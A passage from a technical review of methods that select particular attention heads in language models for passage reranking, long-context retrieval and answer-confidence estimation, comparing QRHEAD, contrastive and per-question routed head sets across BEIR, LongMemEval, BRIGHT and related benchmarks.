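| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.2 | 85.6 | 89.9 | 93.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 45.6 | 77.5 | 88.3 | 95.5 |

The chosen heads did better than the average over all heads in every case, and on LongMemEval that average failed badly in the largest model. A larger model has more heads, so a few useful ones would count for less in its average. That may explain part of the failure, but it can't explain all of it, because the same average worked well on CLIPPER.

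The gains were much smaller on BEIR, a standard collection of search tasks. Its usual measure is nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant passages are nearer the top of the ranking. In its simplest form, a relevant passage in position $t$ of the first ten contributes $1/\log_2(t+1)$, which is 1 in first place and 0.5 in third. Dividing the total by the best possible total gives a score between 0 and 1, usually reported as a percentage. With Llama-3.1-8B, QRHEAD averaged 49.7 over eleven datasets, and ICR, which uses all heads, averaged 48.5. ICR scored slightly higher on FEVER (87.1 against 86.3), Climate-FEVER (25.2 against 24.1) and DBPedia (36.9 against 36.6).

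The advantage of chosen heads grows with text length. Zhang and colleagues chose heads in Llama-3.1-8B using texts of 32,000 tokens, then used those heads on both short and long texts. On LongMemEval, their lead over ICR was 4.0 points at 32,000 tokens and 7.0 points at 128,000. On two BEIR datasets, the lead grew from 3.4 to 7.4 points. One would expect this if fewer heads can pick out the target as the number of competing tokens rises.

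### Random heads and copying heads

Using fewer heads does not help by itself. Zhang and colleagues compared all heads with three sets of 16: random heads, QRHEAD, and the retrieval heads that Wu and colleagues had identified by looking for heads that copy a hidden fact. They shuffled the BEIR passages for this comparison so that the search engine's order could not help.

| Heads used | Llama-3.1-8B, BEIR | Llama-3.1-8B, LongMemEval | Qwen2.5-7B, BEIR | Qwen2.5-7B, LongMemEval |
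|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 random heads | 37.5 | 59.8 | 19.9 | 57.2 |
| All heads | 42.8 | 73.2 | 22.6 | 67.1 |
| 16 copying heads | 43.4 | 81.5 | 27.4 | 70.7 |
| 16 QRHEAD heads | 47.5 | 85.6 | 31.9 | 83.2 |

The average over all heads beats 16 random heads in every column, probably because it includes the useful ones. Someone with no evidence about which heads matter is better off averaging all of them than picking a few at random. The size of the gains is less certain. For Llama on LongMemEval, the all-heads average has a recall of 73.2, while ICR, which also uses every head, has 78.2 in the main comparison.

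QRHEAD and the copying score select quite different heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, they share only eight of their top 32 heads and 32 of their top 64. The copying score counts only words that the model repeats from the hidden fact, so a head that connects a question to a passage that uses different words gets no credit. Zhang and colleagues tested whether QRHEAD's gain on BEIR came from its scoring rule or its example texts. Using the new rule with the old hidden-fact texts raised the BEIR score from 43.4 to 46.8. Also switching to real questions raised it only to 47.5, so most of the gain came from the rule.

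Masking the top 32 QRHEAD heads, about 3% of the total, left Llama-3.1-8B almost unable to find a hidden fact in a long text. Masking the top 32 copying heads did much less damage, even though those heads were chosen using the hidden-fact test. In Qwen2.5-7B, the difference between masking the two sets was clear with 16 heads masked and smaller with 32.

### Heads that also attend to the wrong passage

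QRHEAD scores each head by how much attention it gives the gold passage, regardless of how much it gives the other passages. Suppose one head gives 0.30 of its attention to the gold passage and 0.40 to a misleading one, while another gives them 0.10 and 0.01. The first head gets the higher score, although only the second ranks the gold passage above the misleading one.

Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, therefore score heads by the contrast between passages:

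$$S(h) = \frac{\exp\left(s_h(q,d^+)/t\right)}{\exp\left(s_h(q,d^+)/t\right) + \sum_{d^-}\exp\left(s_h(q,d^-)/t\right)}$$

Here $d^+$ is the gold passage, $d^-$ runs over the irrelevant ones, and $t$ is a constant that sets how sensitive the score is to differences. With $t = 0.1$, the first head in the example scores 0.27 and the second 0.71. Tran and colleagues averaged this score over 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Each question came with one gold passage and 49 that looked relevant but were not. They kept the eight highest-scoring heads. To make the comparison fair, they used the same questions to choose eight heads with the QRHEAD rule.

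The next table gives average nDCG@10 on 15 BEIR datasets. The order from the search engine alone scored 49.1.

| Model | All heads | QRHEAD rule | Contrastive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 47.9 | 48.9 | 50.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.2 | 51.3 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 49.2 | 48.6 | 52.4 |
| Granite-3.2-8B | 49.1 | 50.0 | 51.0 |

Averaging over all heads made the search results worse with Mistral and hardly changed them with Qwen and Granite. On Qwen, the QRHEAD rule did worse than the plain average, so a poorly chosen set of heads can be worse than using all of them.

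The Quora dataset shows this most clearly. The task is to find duplicates of a question among many similar questions, so a head that attends to everything on the topic helps little. With Qwen, averaging all heads scored 71.3, the QRHEAD rule 61.0 and the contrastive rule 81.2. The QRHEAD rule fell below the plain average in all four models. The contrastive rule also fell below the average on Granite, scoring 80.1 against 83.1. None of the three methods matched the search engine's score of 86.7 on this dataset. Tran and colleagues attribute this partly to using the same prompt for every task, and report that prompts written for the dataset helped.

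Passage length also causes errors. A passage's score is the sum of the attention on its tokens, so a long passage can score higher just because it has more of them. Tran and colleagues gathered over 4,000 examples in which the gold passage was at most a fifth as long as the longest irrelevant one, then checked how often the gold passage received the higher score.

| Model and correction | All heads | QRHEAD rule | Contrastive rule |
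|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, uncorrected | 27% | 50% | 56% |
| Mistral-7B, with the "N/A" correction | 57% | 68% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, uncorrected | 31% | 57% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with the "N/A" correction | 59% | 68% | 69% |

Without the length correction, the average over all heads ranked the long irrelevant passage first about 70% of the time. These rankings are errors according to the labels. They are also false links only if no influential head moved information from the long passage, which the labels can't show. The correction helped the average over all heads most, so anyone who adds up head-averaged weights over sentences or passages should correct for length before comparing the totals.

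### How few heads are enough

The best number of heads is often small. On Natural Questions, the contrastive ranking was most accurate with nine heads in Mistral and four in Llama, and Tran and colleagues found that adding lower-ranked heads often reduced accuracy.

Yan, Murawaki and colleagues (2026), in *RE3RANK*, examined why so few heads suffice. They had Qwen3-4B write out its reasoning about a question and its 50 candidate passages, then measured attention from the reasoning to the passages. On 800 labeled questions, they ranked the model's 1,152 heads by attention to the relevant passages and added up the scores of the top heads. Using only the best head put 59.4% of the relevant passages in the top three. Using two heads raised this share to 60.0% and using four raised it to 60.9%, but these differences were not statistically reliable. The share was 1.4 points lower with 16 heads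 than with two, and 4.4 points lower with 64.

Combining heads helps when they make independent mistakes, but the strong heads in this model make mostly the same ones. The best head ranked 55.1% of the 1,848 relevant passages in its top three. An equally accurate head with independent errors would find about 55% of the passages that the best head missed. The next 15 heads by accuracy typically found only 9% of them. The search engine's ranking found 23.6%, although it was less accurate overall than these heads. Averaging the strong heads therefore cancels few errors, and each weaker head adds more noise than new information.

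The same study contains a real example of the problem that the contrastive rule addresses. A head in layer 3 had the fourth-highest attention to relevant passages, but only 18% of its attention to passages went to relevant ones, compared with 40% for the best head. When Yan and colleagues ranked passages by this head alone, the nDCG@10 was 60.9, below the 64.1 of the search engine's original order.

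The choice of tokens from which attention is taken also matters. With the untrained model, Yan and colleagues compared attention from the question with attention from the reasoning, using the two best heads for each. Using the reasoning instead of the question raised average recall in the top three from 69.2% to 71.7% across nine test sets. The reasoning can include names and facts that are missing from the question, which makes the relevant passages easier to locate. When mapping a long text, choosing suitable tokens to take attention from can therefore help about as much as choosing suitable heads.

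### A different set for each question

The methods described so far use one fixed set of heads for all questions. Tian, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Route Queries to Heads for Attention-based Re-ranking*, argue that no fixed set works best everywhere. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, QRHEAD did best on scientific claims, while contrastive heads did best on programming and psychology questions. Neither method consistently beat using all the heads in the middle layers.

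RouteHead, a method by Tian and colleagues, chooses heads separately for each question. To create training data, they first test every head alone and keep the best 64. For each training question, they start with an empty set and repeatedly add the head that improves the ranking most. They stop when no head helps or the set reaches its maximum size, for example eight. They then try replacing each chosen head with one outside the set and keep any replacement that improves the result.

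This search needs the labels, so it can't be used on new questions. Tian and colleagues therefore train a small network, the router, to predict the chosen set from the question alone. The probability of using head $h$ for question $q$ is

$$p_h(q) = \sigma\Big(w^{\top}\big(e_h \odot (W e_q + b)\big)\Big)$$

Here $e_q$ is a vector that the language model computes for the question, $e_h$ is a learned vector for the head, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The matrix $W$ and the vectors $w$ and $b$ are also learned, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Because the formula includes $e_q$, the weights on the heads change with the question, much as the weights that Clark and colleagues used change with the pair of words. Training also penalizes high probabilities, which keeps the sets small.

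Tian and colleagues tested RouteHead on eleven BEIR datasets and on BRIGHT, a harder collection in which finding the right passage takes reasoning.

| Model and test | All heads | QRHEAD | Contrastive | RouteHead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, BEIR | 37.7 | 42.5 | 36.9 | 43.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BEIR | 48.5 | 50.0 | 47.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BEIR | 43.0 | 44.2 | 44.0 | 44.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, BRIGHT | 11.1 | 12.6 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
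| Llama-3.1-8B, BRIGHT | 16.2 | 18.1 | 19.5 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BRIGHT | 14.0 | 14.8 | 15.9 | 16.5 |

RouteHead had the best average in every comparison in this table, but it led the better fixed set by less than one point each time. A good fixed set therefore provides most of the benefit. It is hard to know which set to use, though, since QRHEAD did better on BEIR and contrastive heads did better on BRIGHT. RouteHead scored slightly lower than the contrastive heads on several of BRIGHT's programming and mathematics tasks. Tian and colleagues suggest that the general web questions used to train the router include too few programming and mathematics questions.

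The results also conflict with those of Tran and colleagues. With Llama-3.1-8B on BEIR, contrastive heads scored below the plain average in Tian and colleagues' experiments (47.5 against 48.5) but above it in Tran's (52.1 against 50.2). The two teams used partly different datasets, and Tian and colleagues reranked 200 passages from a keyword search, while Tran and colleagues reranked 40, mostly from a search based on meaning. Neither the number of passages nor the type of search seems to explain the conflict on its own. When Tran and colleagues varied the number of passages on BEIR, contrastive heads beat the plain average every time, and they also beat it on BRIGHT, where the passages came from a keyword search. The cause is still unclear, so it is uncertain whether contrastive heads beat the plain average on BEIR.

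### Which words of an answer to trust

An earlier study used chosen heads to estimate how confident a model is in its answer. A common measure of confidence is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which counts every token equally. But if the question is what Neil Armstrong did on July 20, 1969, the model's certainty about repeating the date says little about whether the answer is right. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2024), in *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood*, therefore weighted the tokens by attention:

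$$C = \sum_i w_i\, \ell_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{a_i}{\sum_{m} a_m}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the log-probability of token $i$ in the answer. To get the attention weights $a_i$, Lin and colleagues showed the model its own answer and asked whether it was correct. They ignored the reply and recorded the attention from the last token of this prompt to each token of the answer.

They then tested each head separately on 1,000 questions. They scored the heads by AUROC, the probability that a randomly picked correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly picked incorrect one (50% is chance). They kept the ten best heads and averaged their weights. Using about ten heads worked better than averaging all of them or using only the best one. Lin and colleagues think the choice of a single best head depends too much on chance in the 1,000 questions. With Mistral-7B, using ten heads instead of counting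 all tokens equally raised the AUROC from 71.1% to 76.7% on Natural Questions, but only from 70.6% to 71.8% on CoQA, a set of questions about short texts.

Averaging all heads still beat weighting tokens equally when the model had just been asked to judge its answer. Lin and colleagues also tested the method without this prompt, using the model's attention immediately after it finished the answer. The all-heads average then did clearly worse than equal weights, but the ten best heads did almost as well as with the prompt. A suitable prompt can therefore offset some of the harm from averaging.

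This is weaker evidence about links between tokens than the search experiments provide. The labels show only whether the whole answer was correct, not which of its words deserved attention. Lin and colleagues also used two language models to produce the labels, counting an answer as correct when both models accepted it. In a check of 720 answers, these labels matched human judgments 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the dataset.

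### Correct links and links the model uses

An attention map should show the passage the model used, which may not be the one labeled as containing the answer. If the model takes its answer from the wrong passage, an accurate map would highlight that passage and be scored as an error. Choosing heads by their agreement with labels therefore favors heads that attend to the correct passage, even when the model took a wrong answer from another one.

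Zhang and colleagues' results for the smallest Llama model show that a model's chosen heads can find the relevant text even when the model answers badly. On CLIPPER, the heads ranked 94.6% of the relevant chapters in the top five. But when the model received only those five chapters, it judged just 24.4% of the claims correctly, about the same as the 25.2% it got with the whole book. The 70B model's heads found 98.2% of the relevant chapters, and that model judged 74.1% of the claims correctly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that small models struggle more with using information than with finding it. A map based on the small model's chosen heads would therefore highlight most of the relevant chapters but explain few of the model's wrong answers.

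Researchers still have to intervene on a head to show that a model relies on it. Masking did this for QRHEAD, but only on the hidden-fact test, not on the search tasks. Tran and colleagues removed the upper half of the layers from their models and found almost the same passage rankings. This reduces the computation the method needs, but it does not show that the model's answers depend on the chosen heads. Attention in one layer depends only on the layers below it, so removing the layers above a head cannot change its attention weights.

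Other sets of heads may also work. In *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B further so that the attention of 16 selected heads would rank passages well. Starting from heads chosen by the QRHEAD rule, they reached a top-three recall of 28.9% on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts. They then selected heads only from certain layers and trained the model again.

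| Heads selected from | Recall in the top three |
|---|---|
| All layers, by the QRHEAD rule | 28.9% |
| Layers 10–17 | 24.5% |
| Layers 17–24 | 28.2% |
| Layers 28–35 | 28.5% |

The heads from layers 17 to 24 did almost as well, although few of them were in the original set. Li and colleagues conclude that training can bring out many different heads' ability to find passages. After such training, good results from a set of heads are not evidence that those heads were already specialized in the original model.

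### The risk of choosing heads from few labels

In a model with 1,000 heads, some could fit a small labeled set by luck. For passage retrieval, though, the choice of heads seems fairly stable. When Zhang and colleagues chose the top 64 heads of Llama-3.1-8B from three separate sets of 128 questions, any two selections shared 51 to 53 heads, and the three selections scored between 49.7 and 49.9 on BEIR. Tran and colleagues chose eight contrastive heads from random samples of questions. On average, two selections shared 7.3 heads with samples of 1,000 questions and 6.5 with samples of 100. If a head dropped out, a very similar one usually replaced it.

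Tran and colleagues also prove a guarantee for their selection. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in true score between the last chosen head and the first rejected one. With $N$ labeled questions and $|\mathcal{H}|$ heads, the chance of selecting any wrong head is at most

$$2\,|\mathcal{H}|\,\exp\left(-\frac{N\Delta^2}{2}\right)$$

In practice, this guarantees very little. The measured gap between the eighth and ninth heads was at most 0.006. For a model with 1,024 heads and 1,000 questions, the formula gives an upper limit of about 2,000, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Lowering the limit to 5% would take about 590,000 labeled questions. The selection is stable in the experiments mainly because the heads near the cutoff are almost interchangeable, so a wrong choice between them does little harm.

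Selecting contrastive heads also worked quite well with other kinds of questions, which getting the same heads from repeated samples doesn't show. When Tran and colleagues repeated the selection with questions about biomedicine, finance and fact-checking, average BEIR scores changed by at most 0.3 points.

The heads for estimating confidence transferred less well. Within one dataset, Lin and colleagues found that the selection questions and the test questions ranked the heads almost identically, with a rank correlation above 0.97. When they chose heads on CoQA and used them on Natural Questions, the improvement over equal token weights with LLaMA2-13B was 1.5 points, compared with 4.3 points for heads chosen on Natural Questions itself. With Mistral-7B, the standard deviation of the results over ten random splits of the data rose from 0.4 to 3.3 points.

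Choosing heads for a single question is the most extreme case. There are about five billion ways to choose up to eight heads from 64 candidates. If a question has only one relevant passage, every set that ranks it first gets a perfect score, so the search may pick among many tied sets largely by chance. Tian and colleagues penalize large sets partly because they expect their training labels to be noisy. The router also learns from many questions, which should average out some of these chance choices.

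Even with plenty of labels, an unsuitable scoring rule can select a useless set of heads. Tran and colleagues ranked heads by the ratio of their attention to relevant and irrelevant passages. On Mistral, this worked almost as well as the contrastive rule. On Qwen3-4B, it produced an average BEIR score of 18.0, compared with 49.2 when attention was averaged across all heads. The ratio rule can put a head at the top even if it gives the relevant passage hardly any attention, because near-zero attention to irrelevant passages can make the ratio enormous.
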